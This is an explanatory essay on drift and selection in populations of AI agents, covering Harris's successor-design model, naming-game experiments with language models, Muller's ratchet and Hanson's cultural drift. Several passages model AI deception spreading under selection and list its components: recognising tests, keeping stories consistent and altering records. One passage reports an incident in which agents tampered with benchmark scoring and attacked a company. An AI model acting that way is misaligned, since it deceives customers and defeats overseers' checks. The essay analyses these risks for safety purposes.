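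Humans control fitness in this model by deciding how much computing power each program's descendants receive, but they do not control the designs. In each generation, the model multiplies every program's share of the population by its fitness, divides the result among its successors according to their probabilities, and rescales the shares to add up to one. If two programs each have half the population and one has twice the other's fitness, the fitter program's successors make up two-thirds of the next generation.

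These rules do not guarantee that fitness rises. In Harris's simplest counterexample, each program designs only one successor. If each successor is worse than the last, which is the most extreme form of variation bias, fitness can fall to zero, and human judgement makes no difference because there is no other program to choose.

When there is more than one line of descent, a program's long-run success depends on what Harris calls its lineage exponent, the average factor by which its descendants multiply per generation. So a brilliant program that designs poor successors can lose to a mediocre one that designs good successors. Biologists call a related effect "survival of the flattest". A virus on a high but narrow fitness peak loses most of its offspring to harmful mutations, so a less fit virus whose mutations do little harm can displace it.

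Harris then looked for a condition that would guarantee improvement. If every program has at least some fixed probability η of producing a successor as fit as itself, the population's long-run average growth is at least η times the highest fitness any design can reach. But average fitness can still rise and fall forever.

A stronger condition, η-locking, does guarantee improvement. It requires every program to have a probability of at least η of producing a locked copy, which has the same fitness and produces only copies of itself. Some descendants of a good design therefore keep it permanently, whatever the others design. The fittest locked lines grow fastest and crowd out the rest. Harris proves that average fitness then approaches the highest reachable value, if that value is finite. If fitness has no upper limit, each new record-breaking program can produce many worthless successors,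 so a large minority or even a majority of the population may repeatedly be useless.

Fitness here means success in obtaining computing power, which may differ from usefulness to people. Harris examined a case in which human judges reward both real capability and deception. An AI's fitness is the sum of the two contributions, and its designs for one do not affect its designs for the other. With η-locking and an upper limit on fitness, both contributions approach their maximum, because the total can reach its highest possible value only if each part does.

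This conclusion assumes that any level of capability can occur with any level of deception. If deceptive designs had to be less capable, the highest total might include little deception. Harris suggests basing reproduction on objective measures, such as performance on a computing task, so that fooling a human evaluator brings no reward. He acknowledges that AIs could still exploit flaws in the task. The model also leaves out communication between AIs and the merging of codebases, so it omits much of the borrowing between lineages that Boudry and Friederich emphasised.

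### What a finite cap would change

Harris's equations track expected shares without sampling noise, as if the population were infinitely large. Lo and Zhao's model similarly simplifies by treating each lineage as a continuum of instances. *Understanding evolutionary and ecological dynamics using a continuum limit* gives an example of what such simplifications can hide. Without noise, its model settles at a steady mixture of two variants, but when noise is included, the mixture keeps fluctuating and spends most of its time close to having only one of them.

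In Harris's model, a program's share can become tiny but never reaches zero, so a superior locked program always takes over eventually. Under a cap of ten agents, a program that is still present has at least one agent. If it has only one and its advantage is 1%, the Moran formula gives it about a 90% chance of dying out. The tree never produces the same program again, so the design is then lost unless someone has kept the file.

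Noise can also leave a population permanently locked. Suppose η is 10%, so that a tenth of the unlocked programs' successors become locked in each generation, while locked programs never produce unlocked successors. Suppose also that the unlocked programs are no fitter on average than the locked ones. In a population of ten, the expected number of unlocked agents falls below one after about 22 generations. When the last one disappears, no new designs can arise, and the population keeps the programs and values it happens to have. Harris's infinite population avoids this because a vanishingly small unlocked share keeps producing new designs, including the best ones. In a population of 100,000, the expected number of unlocked agents would still fall below one after about 110 generations, unless the unlocked programs improved quickly enough to offset the losses to locking.

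Without locking, a cap would make the designers' tendencies matter more relative to the rewards for deception. Suppose AIs design honest successors to deceptive programs ten times as often as they design deceptive successors to honest ones, and deception brings 1% more copies. By the odds formula, a population of ten would be deceptive about 10% of the time, and a population of 1,000 almost always. If human judges were so easy to fool that deception brought 50% more copies, even the population of ten would be deceptive 79% of the time.

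Harris also warns that high average fitness may not prevent a catastrophe if a single bad program can cause one, because the share of such programs can approach zero without reaching it. If one agent in 10,000 is dangerous, a population of 100,000 contains about ten dangerous agents at any time, while a population of 100 contains one only about 1% of the time. Weaker selection in the smaller population could offset this advantage by letting dangerous variants become more common, but their share would have to rise a thousandfold before it contained as many of them as the larger one.

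## Drift measured in populations of language models

The figures for drift so far have come from theory. Since 2025, researchers have also measured how chance and preference compete in groups of language models that learn from one another. In these experiments, a word spreads among the agents, and nobody copies the agents themselves or shuts them down during a run. An agent picks up a word by seeing another agent use it, so each use serves as a copy.

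### Groups of 8 and groups of 800

The experiments use the naming game, which originated in 1995 work by Luc Steels, later a co-author of *Evolvable AI*. Agents repeatedly meet in pairs and choose a name for the same object. Each agent remembers its recent meetings but learns nothing about the group as a whole. The experiments test whether the group ends up with one name.

In *When Is Collective Intelligence a Lottery?*, Tanaka (2026) ran a version of the game with OpenAI's GPT-4o and two names, Dog and Cat. At each step, a program picked a speaker and a listener at random. The speaker chose a name, and the listener added it to a memory of the last ten names it had received. Neither name was correct, and the agents received no reward for agreeing.

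The winning name varied from run to run in groups of eight, but Cat won consistently in groups of 800. GPT-4o apparently had a slight preference for Cat, which chance could outweigh only in the smaller groups. In another experiment, with 24 agents and three labels, each label won some of the runs. Tanaka concludes that agreement among language models is not in itself evidence that they reasoned their way to an answer or pooled what they know.

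### How one random choice becomes a consensus

Tanaka explains these results with a model that reduces each agent to a set of probabilities. Suppose every agent starts with a 50% chance of saying Dog. The first speaker has to pick a word and happens to say Dog. The listener treats this as evidence and moves a fraction α, the adaptation rate, of the way towards certainty. With α = 0.5, its chance of saying Dog rises from 50% to 75%. When the listener speaks, it will probably say Dog and raise another agent's chance of saying it. A word that no agent preferred at the start can take over the group through such accidents, a process Tanaka calls memetic drift.

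The noise arises because speakers have to choose one word. If they could pass on their exact probabilities, a group that started at 50% would stay there, because every message would match the listener's own. At the other extreme, when α = 1, the listener fully adopts each word it hears. The words then follow a Moran process, and each word's chance of taking over the group equals its starting share, as for a neutral variant.

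### The crossover from drift to selection

To add selection, Tanaka gives every speaker a small bias, h, which multiplies its odds of saying the favoured word by e^h. With h = 0.01, a speaker that would have said Cat 50% of the time says it 50.25% of the time. The model also includes m, the number of words a speaker sends in each message. A longer message gives a more accurate sample of what the speaker believes, so it contains less noise. From an even start, the favoured word wins with a probability of about

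1 / (1 + e^−Γ), where Γ = mNh / α

Kimura's formula gives the same expression for a variant that starts with half the population, but with Ns as the exponent. Here h replaces the advantage s, and mN/α replaces the population size N.

Chance and bias are about equally strong when Γ is 1 or −1. This happens at a group size of about α/(m|h|), where |h| is the size of the bias regardless of which word it favours. If α = 0.5, m = 1 and h = 0.01, that size is 50 agents. The favoured word would then win about 54% of runs in groups of eight, 73% in groups of 50, and all but one in nine million in groups of 800.

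Sending two words per message would lower the crossover to 25 agents. Halving α would do the same, because listeners that change slowly hear more messages before they commit. Two groups of the same size can therefore be on opposite sides of the crossover even if their members have the same bias.

The figure of 50 is rough, because the formula assumes that all agents hold similar beliefs. When listeners move halfway towards every word they hear, their beliefs soon spread out. This adds noise, and agents that are already nearly certain respond less to a small bias. Allowing for both effects in the same model doubles the crossover to about 100 agents. At α = 1, every agent is certain of the last word it heard, and a bias of this kind has no effect.

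### Scaling tests in GPT-4o and Claude Haiku 4.5

Under the model, if the number of agents in a neutral group doubles, early interactions should move the group, on average, a quarter as far towards agreement, and consensus should take four times as many interactions. Each agent then takes part in twice as many interactions before consensus, in line with the earlier result for neutral takeovers.

Tanaka tested this with GPT-4o and Claude Haiku 4.5, using three meaningless five-character labels and nine group sizes from two to 32. A group counted as agreeing when an index of agreement reached 0.9, or about 95% of agents using one label. Both models followed the predicted pattern closely, and one value of α per model fitted the curves for all group sizes. In a separate test, GPT-4o agents in groups of four sent m labels per message, with m ranging from one to four. The early movement towards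 agreement fell roughly in proportion to 1/m, as predicted.

Each point in the test of group size comes from only five runs. The runs stopped after 30N interactions, where N is the number of agents, and the consensus times include only runs that ended in agreement, so the slowest runs in the larger groups may be missing. These tests measure the speed of drift, while the evidence that bias takes over in larger groups of live agents comes from the GPT-4o runs with Dog and Cat.

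### Preferences that appear only in groups

In *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems*, Flint, Aiello and colleagues (2025) had already found that larger groups were more predictable. In their version of the game, both players choose a word at the same time. Each gains 100 points if the words match and loses 50 if they differ. Players remember their last five rounds. The researchers tested four models (GPT-4o, Llama 3.1 70B, Phi-4 and Qwen's QwQ-32B) on 11 pairs of words, such as "her" and "his", from a benchmark of social stereotypes.

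The researchers simulated most of their groups. With two possible words, an agent that remembers at most five rounds can be in only 1,365 memory states. They measured each model's probability of choosing each word in every state, stored the results, and had simulated agents choose words according to those probabilities. This let them simulate groups of many thousands. In three cases they also ran live agents, and the results closely matched the simulations.

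Groups of 24 agents often behaved differently from single agents. GPT-4o had no initial preference between "White" and "African", but groups of GPT-4o agents settled on "African" more often. Llama initially preferred "straight" to "gay", but groups of Llama agents tended to settle on "gay". Testing one agent with an empty memory would not reveal this bias, because it comes from how the model responds once its memory contains other agents' choices.

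The favoured word won more reliably as groups grew. Across four increasing group sizes, the share of GPT-4o runs that ended on "African" rose from 63% to 72%, 98% and 100%. Luck stopped affecting the outcome above a threshold size, where every run that reached agreement ended on the same word. This threshold varied several thousandfold, from two agents for Llama choosing between "short" and "tall" to about 10,000 for Qwen choosing between "Black" and "White".

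Group size could also change which word was favoured. Llama's groups favoured "gay" only when they had at least six members. Cutting a Llama group from 24 agents to four would therefore reverse its bias and make the outcome less certain. A fixed advantage s cannot produce this reversal, since reducing N only weakens its effect.

Agents in this game gain by matching their partners, so a word's success depends on how many others already use it. Flint and colleagues calculated that, in an infinitely large group, agreement on either word was stable for many combinations of model and words. In those cases, the favoured word wins because a group with empty memories starts on its side of the dividing line between the two outcomes. If the group had already settled on the other word, a few agents using the favoured one would not change the group's choice. By contrast, a variant with a constant advantage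 can spread in a large population even when it starts out rare.

### The dispute over data leakage

An earlier study by three of the same researchers, published in *Science Advances* in 2025, reported that language models form shared conventions without central direction. Christopher Barrie and Petter Törnberg objected that the models might be reproducing their training data, which includes published work on coordination games that describes groups reaching agreement. They also argued that consensus is trivial when models keep the last successful word, as the game encourages them to do.

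Barrie and Törnberg tested whether a model recognised the game by showing it the instructions and asking what they resembled. According to *Reply to "Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage"* (Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli, 2025), the model identified a coordination game, said that the best move after a success was to repeat it, and predicted rapid agreement.

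The reply pointed out that the model had described a game between two players. The three researchers asked several models, five times each, whether they faced one opponent or a population, and every answer was one opponent. In a population, different pairs succeed with different words, so the group can agree only if agents give up words that worked. If every agent kept its first successful word, as the model recommended, the group would never agree.

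Flint Ashery and colleagues also cited runs in which a small group of agents that always used the same alternative word overturned an established convention. In some Llama groups, a settled convention collapsed without any such agents. Memorising that groups converge and stay converged would not produce either result. The researchers acknowledged that it is difficult to test conclusively whether instructions override what a model learned in training.

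The objection is weaker against the evidence for drift. Prior knowledge might explain why agents copy each other, but it cannot explain why the same model settles on Dog in one run and Cat in the next. It could well explain the bias towards Cat, since a model's preferences come largely from training, but a bias from training still counts as selection. The objection matters more for predicting how agents will behave in other settings. Models that adopt each other's words because they recognise a coordination game might not adopt each other's habits at work. Tanaka's version partly addresses this concern because it has no points to win, but its instructions still tell the agents that both players are choosing a label for the same thing.

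### Temperature and networks

A language model's temperature setting controls how much randomness goes into its choice of words, so it may affect drift. In *Microscopic dynamics of consensus formation in multi-agent LLM Naming Games*, De Nobili, Iyer and colleagues (August 2026) varied the temperature in three small open models, with 50 to 150 agents per group, and found that its effect differed by model. Raising it from 0.05 to 2 made Llama groups take about four times as long to agree but did not affect Mistral groups. Groups of 150 agents running Microsoft's Phi-3 agreed at the highest temperature but had still not agreed after 175,000 interactions at the lowest.

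The instructions in this study complicate the comparison. The listener saw its list of words and a new one, and had to answer yes or no to "Do we add w to the list?", where w was the new word. The program added the word anyway if the listener answered no, and made both agents discard all their other words if it answered yes. The answers may therefore be poor evidence of how readily these models would accept a name under rules they understood. The study also measured how long agreement took but not which word won, so its results cannot separate random drift from bias. In the paper, "drift" means a net tendency towards order, not random change.

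In October, *Network topology shapes consensus and vulnerability in LLM populations* (Passaro, Flint and colleagues, 2026) reported simulations of 1,000 to 100,000 agents, based on the stored probabilities from the 2025 study of group size. In some arrangements agents could meet anyone, and in others they could meet only their neighbours in a network. The researchers ran each arrangement at least 300 times. For 40 of the 42 combinations of model and word pair that always reached agreement, the same word usually won in every network and at every size.

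The two exceptions both involved GPT-4o. When all agents could meet, "she" beat "he" in 95% of runs with 1,000 agents and in every run with more agents. When each agent had four fixed neighbours, "he" won 71% of runs with 1,000 agents, 95% with 10,000 and all of them with 100,000. Luck matters less in larger populations, so the reversal must come from a bias whose direction depends on which agents can meet. A rule that limits which agents may communicate could therefore change what a population favours without changing its size.

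Even where drift is negligible, a small minority of agents can decide the outcome. In networks of 10,000 agents where some had many more connections than others, Passaro and colleagues measured how many agents that never changed their word it took to overturn an established convention. The median was 16% of the population when these agents were placed at random and 3% when they held the best-connected positions.

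### Text that passes from model to model

Agents can also influence one another through published text, which later models learn from. Riis (2026), in *Drift and selection in LLM text ecosystems*, treats this text as the population and each word position in it as an individual. In the simplest case, a model learns how often each word occurs in a body of M words and then writes M new words at random with those frequencies. The new text replaces the old, and the next model learns from it. This is exactly the Wright–Fisher model. A word that occurs once may therefore vanish in the first round, and a word that vanishes can never return.

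Usually only part of the text is new. Let f be the share that the model replaces in each round (Riis calls this share α, but it has nothing to do with the adaptation rate in the naming game). A word that fills k of the M positions eventually takes over the whole text with probability k/M, whatever f is. The share replaced affects only the speed. Following the convention for diploid organisms, Riis gives the effective population size as M/[2f(2 − f)]. Without that doubling, it is

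Ne = M / [f(2 − f)]

When all the text is replaced each round (f = 1), the effective size is M, as in an ordinary Wright–Fisher population. Replacing only a quarter raises it to about 2.3M, so drift is less than half as fast. The formula assumes that the retained words are a random sample of the old text. The main part of the paper instead uses a rule that keeps the old frequencies exactly in the retained share, which makes the effective size M/f², or 16M when a quarter is replaced. The retention rule can therefore affect drift as much as the amount of text retained.

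Single-word frequencies leave out some of the structure of real text, so Riis also ran the cycle with models that predict each word from the previous two, starting from about four million words of Arthur Conan Doyle's fiction. After 12 rounds of full replacement, 47% of the original distinct words and 21% of the distinct three-word sequences remained. When the models replaced only a quarter of the text each round, 86% of the words and 72% of the sequences remained. The theory of drift is no longer exact for these models, and Riis does not claim that modern language models work this way. But rare forms still disappear first when models learn from finite samples of each other's output.

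Filtering the text before the next model sees it introduces selection. In Riis's mathematical results, filtering for quality or correctness can preserve structure that unfiltered copying would lose. In the Conan Doyle experiment, filtering for phrases the model could easily continue made the text more repetitive.

The population here consists of words, so capping the number of agents does not necessarily make it smaller. Ten agents running continuously could write as much as 1,000 running occasionally. However, the formula treats every new word as a separate random draw. If each of the ten agents wrote everything in its own tone, tone would drift roughly as it would in a population of ten, even if the agents wrote millions of words.

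### From words to values

Choosing Dog over Cat has no downside for an agent and affects none of its other decisions. A value such as honesty affects many decisions, and developers train models to keep it. Agents that readily adopt each other's names for an object might therefore be much slower to adopt each other's willingness to mislead a customer. In Tanaka's model, α could be far smaller and h far larger for values than for names. No experiment described here measured either quantity for a value. The closest is the training-loop experiment described earlier, which followed one model at a time and mostly found strong selection.

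An operator can also easily undo the changes in the naming game by clearing the agents' memories, because the weights stay the same. The changes could last if agents passed their memories to their successors, like the support agents that inherit notes about cancellation fees. Chance would then affect both what agents learn from each other and which agents the operator copies. A copy cap would strengthen both kinds of drift if it reduced the number of agents that communicate. The experiments tested only drift in what agents learn from each other.

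### One winner in ten runs

Tanaka proposes using drift as a baseline when looking for selection, as geneticists do. If two names start out equally common and neither has an advantage, each should win about half of all runs. The probability that the same name wins all ten of ten runs is then only 1 in 512, so such a result is strong evidence of bias. A seven-to-three split is weak evidence, because chance produces a split at least that uneven about a third of the time.

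This calculation holds only if the runs are independent. If every prompt listed Cat first, Cat might win ten runs only because models tend to pick the first option. Tanaka therefore shuffled the order of the words, as did Flint and colleagues.

A small bias is hard to detect in small groups, where drift is strongest. With the bias in the worked example, the favoured word wins 54% of runs among eight agents, and distinguishing this from an even split at two standard errors would take about 630 runs. Among 50 agents, about 19 runs would be enough. Repeating the experiment at several group sizes can also help reveal a bias, because a consistent bias makes one word win more often as the group grows, while without any bias each word should win half the runs at every size.

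A real capped population runs only once, and its outcome is weak evidence of selection. From an even start, variant A would take over half the time by pure chance, so even a bias that guaranteed A's victory would make that outcome only twice as likely. A detailed log can also mislead. In the earlier example of ten agents split evenly between A and B, neither variant has an advantage, and the split changes 25 times on average before one wins. If A wins, it has gained exactly five more agents than it lost, so a typical log shows 15 gains and ten losses. An auditor who used that ratio to measure selection would wrongly conclude that A had a 50% advantage.

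The same problem arises when agents influence each other outside a game. Passaro and colleagues cite an incident in July 2026 in which about 1,200 OpenAI agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, worked together to tamper with a benchmark's scoring, and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. A record of this single incident can show how the agents came to cooperate, but not how often they would have cooperated if the first few messages had been different.

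An operator who had saved a fleet's weights, prompts and memories could restart it ten times from the same point in a simulated environment and count how often each variant won, which is impossible with wild animals. The simulation would have to reproduce how customers choose, and any mistake in it would affect all ten runs the same way. Separate companies under the same cap could also serve as repeated runs, unless they all used the same model to write their new prompts, as in the earlier example of 100 companies.

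## Whether random value change is safer than selected value change

Even if an operator could prove that the values of a capped fleet were changing by drift, nobody could tell from this alone whether the fleet was safer than one under selection. The warnings about selfish AI and the theory of small populations together suggest an argument that it would be, although nobody appears to have published it in this form:

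1. Selection among AI agents favours harmful traits.
2. A tight copy cap weakens selection.
3. Random change has no tendency towards harm.
4. A tight cap therefore makes harmful change less likely.

The first premise is Hendrycks's. Boudry and Friederich deny it, arguing that the people who choose among AI systems mostly prefer harmless ones. Both sides could be right about different traits. Customers might drop a companion agent that insults them and renew one that flatters them, removing one bad trait and spreading another. The argument holds only if selection does more harm than good overall, which nobody has measured. One point in its favour is that people can only select against harm they notice, and an agent can hide some of it.

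The second premise holds only for traits whose advantage is below about 1/N, where N is the effective population size. In a population of ten, a variant with a 50% advantage has a 34% chance of taking over, compared with 10% for a neutral variant. An agent that breaks the law without getting caught, as in Hendrycks's example, could easily have an advantage that large. Fewer law-breakers would normally arise among ten agents than among 1,000, which is an argument for the cap, but that benefit doesn't come from drift.

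The third premise is true of drift itself. If 30% of agents are dishonest and honesty doesn't affect copying, the expected share stays at 30%. However, the new variants that enter the population may be biased towards bad values, as in the earlier calculations with biased variation. *The fundamental theorem of natural selection with mutations* quotes the geneticist James Crow's remark that "most mutations, if they have any effect at all, are harmful".

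When Crow said that random mutations are usually harmful, he meant harmful to the organism. A change that makes an agent crash also makes it less likely to be copied, but it endangers hardly anyone. A random change could as easily damage an agent's ability to deceive as its honesty. Crow's rule is therefore a reason to consider drift unsafe only where agents are copied because they serve people well.

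### Traits that take many steps

The best argument that drift is safer than selection is that drift rarely produces anything complicated. An eye has many parts that work together, and it could evolve because selection preserved each small improvement until the next one arose. Skilled deception may also require several abilities that work together. An agent might have to recognise when someone is testing it, keep its story consistent over months, and know which records to alter.

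Suppose skilled deception has ten components, each of which raises the rate of copying by 1%, and new variants gain and lose each component equally often. If new variants are rare, the odds formula applies to each component separately. A population of ten has any given component about 52% of the time, so it has all ten about 0.15% of the time (0.52¹⁰). A population of 1,000 has all ten more than 99.9% of the time.

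The contrast is greater if new variants lose components more often than they gain them. If they lose each component ten times as often, the population of ten has the full set about one ten-billionth of the time, while the population of 1,000 still has it more than 99% of the time.

The same calculation applies to complicated good traits. An agent that reliably protects third parties has to notice that an instruction would hurt someone, find out who can authorise an exception, and hold its position when a customer pushes back. If each of these abilities gives the agent only 1% more copies, drift will break them up as easily as it breaks up the components of deception.

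The argument also assumes that agents acquire deception one component at a time. A language model has already learned from human writing how people deceive each other, and one sentence in a system prompt may be enough to make it use that knowledge. An AI that designs its successor, as in Harris's theory, could also supply all ten components at once. An agent with all ten would have a combined advantage of about 10%. If one copy in 10,000 were such an agent, a successful takeover would begin about every 6,700 generations in a population of ten. This is slower than in a population of 1,000, where one would begin about every 100 generations, but far faster than drift could assemble the trait one component at a time.

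A defender of drift could reasonably answer that a designer able to add deception in one step could also add honesty in one step. But then the outcome depends mainly on what designers tend to produce. Drift protects most when changes are small and blind, as in ordinary mutation, and much less when capable AI systems write the new variants.

### The drift barrier

A tight cap also weakens purifying selection. The geneticist Michael Lynch proposed that drift therefore limits how good a trait can become, a limit biologists call the drift barrier. As selection improves the trait, the remaining improvements get smaller. Once the next improvement would raise fitness by less than about 1 divided by the effective population size, selection can no longer reliably favour it.

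Suppose an agent that misleads customers in a certain share of its tasks loses the same share of its renewals, and each improvement halves that share. Cutting the share from 20% to 10% gives an advantage of about 12%, which is barely enough for selection to act on in a population of ten. The next halving gives an advantage of less than 6%, and whether it spreads depends mostly on chance. In a population of 1,000, selection keeps favoring improvements until agents mislead customers in only 0.1% or 0.2% of tasks. If new variants tend to make agents worse, each population will settle near the rate at which selection becomes too weak to overcome chance.

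Lynch's main evidence is the mutation rate. Most mutations are harmful, so selection should favour more accurate copying of DNA until the remaining gains are too small for it to act on. Species with larger effective populations should therefore have lower mutation rates. *Phylogenetic divergence of cell biological features* reports that the mutation rate per DNA letter falls roughly in inverse proportion to effective population size, across a thousandfold range of sizes. It also reports that enzymes in secondary metabolism, where selection is probably weaker, are on average about 30 times less efficient than those in central metabolism. In *Rapid evolution of mutation rate and spectrum*, populations without one of their DNA repair systems soon evolved lower mutation rates by other routes, so selection can act on mutation rates quickly.

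The exact position of the barrier is less certain. *The rate and molecular spectrum of mutation are selectively maintained in yeast* estimated it for a range of species and found that every one had a mutation rate above its estimated barrier. Baker's yeast has about 1.7 mutations per thousand copies of its functional genome, more than 3,000 times the estimated barrier. Something other than drift may therefore keep mutation rates high. *What sets the mutation rate of a cell type* accepts the 100- to 1,000-fold difference between single-celled organisms and vertebrates, but doubts that the theory explains the smaller differences among mammals. These results support the expectation that small populations tolerate more faults, but not a precise prediction of how many.

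An operator can copy a file exactly and check the result, so copying AI agents accurately does not require selection. The barrier matters for traits that change when somebody retrains an agent or rewrites its instructions.

### Muller's ratchet and mutational meltdown

Damage can also accumulate in a small population that reproduces by copying. The geneticist Hermann Muller pointed out that, by bad luck, the individuals with the fewest harmful mutations may all fail to leave a copy free of new damage. If harmful changes almost never reverse, the population cannot recover that class, and the second-best individuals become the best available. Eventually they are lost in the same way. Joseph Felsenstein named the process Muller's ratchet because each loss is irreversible, like the turn of a ratchet. Sexual species can escape it by combining the undamaged parts of two parents, and merging models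 might sometimes do the same for AI.

Suppose one copy in 1,000 loses a little reliability, enough to reduce its rate of copying by 1%, and no copy regains it. A population of ten then loses the last of its most reliable agents about once every 1,000 generations, compared with about once every 200,000 generations for a population of 1,000. If agents run for a day on average, that is about every three years for the small population and every 500 years for the large one.

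Researchers have seen the ratchet's effects in laboratory populations of RNA viruses, bacteria and yeast, according to *Muller's Ratchet and compensatory mutation in Caenorhabditis briggsae mitochondrial genome evolution*, which also mentions indirect evidence from prairie chickens and New Zealand birds. But the theory can predict more decay than actually occurs. The Amazon molly is an all-female fish that reproduces by cloning, and *Quantifying the threat of extinction from Muller's ratchet* calculated that, under a range of realistic assumptions, the ratchet should already have driven it extinct. Either those assumptions are wrong or something slows the ratchet, such as rare exchanges of DNA or new mutations that compensate for old ones.

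The decline may speed up if damaged individuals leave so few offspring that the population shrinks. Drift then becomes stronger, harmful mutations spread more often, and the population shrinks further. Biologists call this mutational meltdown. Lansch‐Justen, Cusseddu and colleagues (2022), in *The extinction time under mutational meltdown driven by high mutation rates*, calculated how long a meltdown takes to drive a population extinct, partly because doctors might trigger a meltdown in a virus with drugs that raise its mutation rate.

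*Mutation accumulation in Tetrahymena* describes an experiment that repeatedly cut populations of a single-celled organism down to very few individuals. An average of 1.25 clones went extinct at each of these bottlenecks, compared with 0.01 in a similar experiment on yeast and 0.06 in one on bacteria. Tetrahymena also gains and loses whole chromosomes when it divides, which, according to the paper, explains the high rate better than ordinary mutations alone. The figure is therefore a poor guide to other populations.

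Small populations can also decline because too few helpful mutations arise to keep up with a changing environment. *Extinction vortices are driven more by a shortage of beneficial mutations* calls this mutational drought and considers it the greater danger. A capped fleet might similarly never produce a useful safeguard against a new kind of fraud, though developers could avoid this by deliberately designing new variants.

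A full meltdown seems unlikely under a copy cap because customers who still need agents will keep the slots full. But the ratchet could still continue, leaving a fleet of constant size whose agents gradually got worse. If somebody noticed the decline, an operator with an archive could reverse it by restoring an earlier copy.

The ratchet destroys only what selection was maintaining, so these biological arguments do not always count against drift. Weaker selection lets honesty decay if customers favour honest agents, and skill at flattery decay if they favour flatterers. Competence is less likely to decay because customers notice it easily. A programming agent that fails half its tasks will lose far more than 10% of its renewals, so even a population of ten will keep its competence while subtler values change at random. The agents could then remain highly capable but have unpredictable values,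 which is more dangerous than if their competence decayed too.

### A random walk through many values

Drift may also be harmful because acceptable values are a small part of the possible range. A simple model shows how quickly random change can move an agent's values outside that part. The values are a list of separate numbers, such as how much weight the agent gives to honesty and how readily it takes risks. Each number starts at an ideal value of 0 and is acceptable between −1 and 1. Each time a new variant takes over, every number moves up or down by a random amount, with a standard deviation of 0.1.

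Random steps partly cancel, so after t takeovers the standard deviation of each number is 0.1 × √t. After 25 takeovers it is 0.5, and any one number has about a 95.4% chance of being acceptable. The chance that 100 independent numbers are all acceptable is 0.954¹⁰⁰, or about 1%.

| Takeovers | 1 value acceptable | All of 10 acceptable | All of 100 acceptable |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 99.8% | 98% | 85% |
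| 25 | 95% | 63% | 1% |
| 100 | 68% | 2% | practically 0% |

A cap doesn't make neutral takeovers more frequent, as the earlier calculation showed, but it increases the number of values that can drift. Suppose a large population has 100 values, and selection keeps 90 of them close to the ideal but doesn't affect the other ten. After 25 takeovers, there is about a 63% chance that all 100 are acceptable. If a tight cap lets those 90 drift too, the chance falls to 1%.

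But selection in a bad direction can be worse than drift. If customers' preferences moved a value by 0.1 in the same direction at every takeover, it would reach the limit in ten takeovers. A value that moved at random would typically take around 100 takeovers to move that far. Even an agent with 100 drifting values would have an 85% chance that all of them were acceptable after ten takeovers.

The model may exaggerate the danger because an agent's values probably don't vary independently. If training mostly moves them together along a few common directions, the column for ten values is a better guide than the one for 100. The model may also exaggerate the danger because people tolerate a wide range of values in their colleagues. Doubling the acceptable range would let the walk continue for four times as many takeovers with the same chance of success, but it would not stop the walk. Stopping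 it requires something that pulls the values back, such as selection for good values or a developer who measures them and retrains the agents.

### The same average with a wider spread

In the 1950s, biologists began a long argument about the land snail *Cepaea nemoralis*. Its shells are pink, brown or yellow, and the most common colour varies between populations. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, selection in different environments could explain this, but so could chance. As early as 1873, John Gulick had noticed snails with quite different forms living in very similar conditions.

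Drift makes populations differ even though it leaves the expected average unchanged. Suppose 100 companies each run a fleet of agents, half of them careful and half careless, and being careful doesn't affect an agent's chance of being copied. Each fleet is replaced ten times, and each new agent copies a random agent from the previous generation. About half of all agents will still be careful. But the standard deviation of the careful share across fleets will be about five percentage points if each fleet has 1,000 agents, and about 40 if each has ten. Many of the ten-agent fleets will already be entirely careful or careless.

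Whether this spread matters depends on how the agents do damage. Suppose one agent writes a report, a different one checks it, and a mistake gets through only if both are careless. In a fleet with five careful and five careless agents, both are careless for 5/10 × 4/9 of the reports, or 22%. After drift has made every fleet uniform, about half of the fleets have only careless agents, so the average across fleets rises to about 50%. The average share of careless agents hasn't changed, but checking no longer helps because a careless writer now always has a careless checker.

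The opposite happens if a report fails whenever either agent is careless. The failure rate falls from 78% in mixed fleets to 50% in uniform ones. If each careless agent causes a fixed amount of damage on its own, the spread does not change the expected total damage.

Customers can compare many separate fleets and move to a better one, but a country with a single fleet gets only one outcome, and a 50% average then means an even chance that every agent is careless. People who would accept moderate, predictable losses but not a small chance of disaster should therefore be more wary of drift than its average effect suggests.

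### Robin Hanson on cultural drift

The economist Robin Hanson argues in *Our Big Oops* that something similar has already gone wrong with human societies, because the natural selection of cultures that made humanity successful has broken down. Three hundred years ago, humanity had hundreds of thousands of largely independent peasant cultures. When one of them developed harmful habits, famine, war or disease soon destroyed it, and its neighbours took its place. Since then, these cultures have merged into a few hundred national ones, and then into a single culture shared by the world's elites. Peace and wealth have removed most of these pressures, and activists change norms faster than before.

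Hanson's concern is limited to norms that a whole society shares and that nobody can easily change alone. He thinks selection still works well for technologies and business practices, because companies and individuals can easily try new ones. *Trying to understand Hanson’s Cultural Drift argument* summarises his starting point as the claim that evolution between species matters more than evolution within them, and that the same is true of cultures.

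Hanson's population therefore consists of cultures. Eight billion people with the same norms count as one member, much as 30,000 instances with the same weights count as one variant. The population size he worries about could fall close to one even while the number of people kept growing.

His clearest example of the resulting dysfunction is falling fertility. He expects the world's population and economy to peak and then decline, and innovation to stop. Insular religious groups such as the Amish, whose numbers have doubled every 20 years, could dominate the world within a few centuries.

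Hanson uses "drift" more broadly than geneticists do. He includes both random walks away from useful behaviour and a predictable return to human tendencies, such as laziness and selfishness, that cultural selection once held back. The second resembles variation bias, which affects a population more when selection weakens.

A critic on a blog about cultural evolution disputes both the word "drift" and the diagnosis that too many undirected changes are the problem. *The infertility epidemic* (2025) attributes low fertility to strong selection among memes, ideas and habits that spread from person to person. A meme can spread faster if its carriers spend their time teaching and persuading instead of raising children. The critic also argues that, if the diagnosis were right, mathematics, science and technology should have decayed too.

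Hanson's distinction between easy and difficult changes answers the critic's objection for technology, because one company can adopt a better machine without waiting for everyone else. Language, which is also on the critic's list, is harder for Hanson to explain, because nobody can change a language alone, yet languages still work. One theory attributes the fall in birth rates to weak selection among cultures and the other attributes it to strong selection among memes, so the fall is weak evidence for either.

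*Considerations on Cultural Drift*, written after an interview with Hanson, is more sympathetic. It agrees that the dominant culture is badly adapted and getting worse, but doubts that innovation will collapse. It quotes the anthropologists Robert Boyd and Peter Richerson, who are widely regarded as co-founders of the field of cultural evolution (Walker, *Robert Boyd & Peter Richerson*). Boyd thinks science now depends more on specialised institutions than on the number of people, and says he would worry more if there were only 100,000 people left. Hanson replied that Boyd probably doesn't know the relevant economic research.

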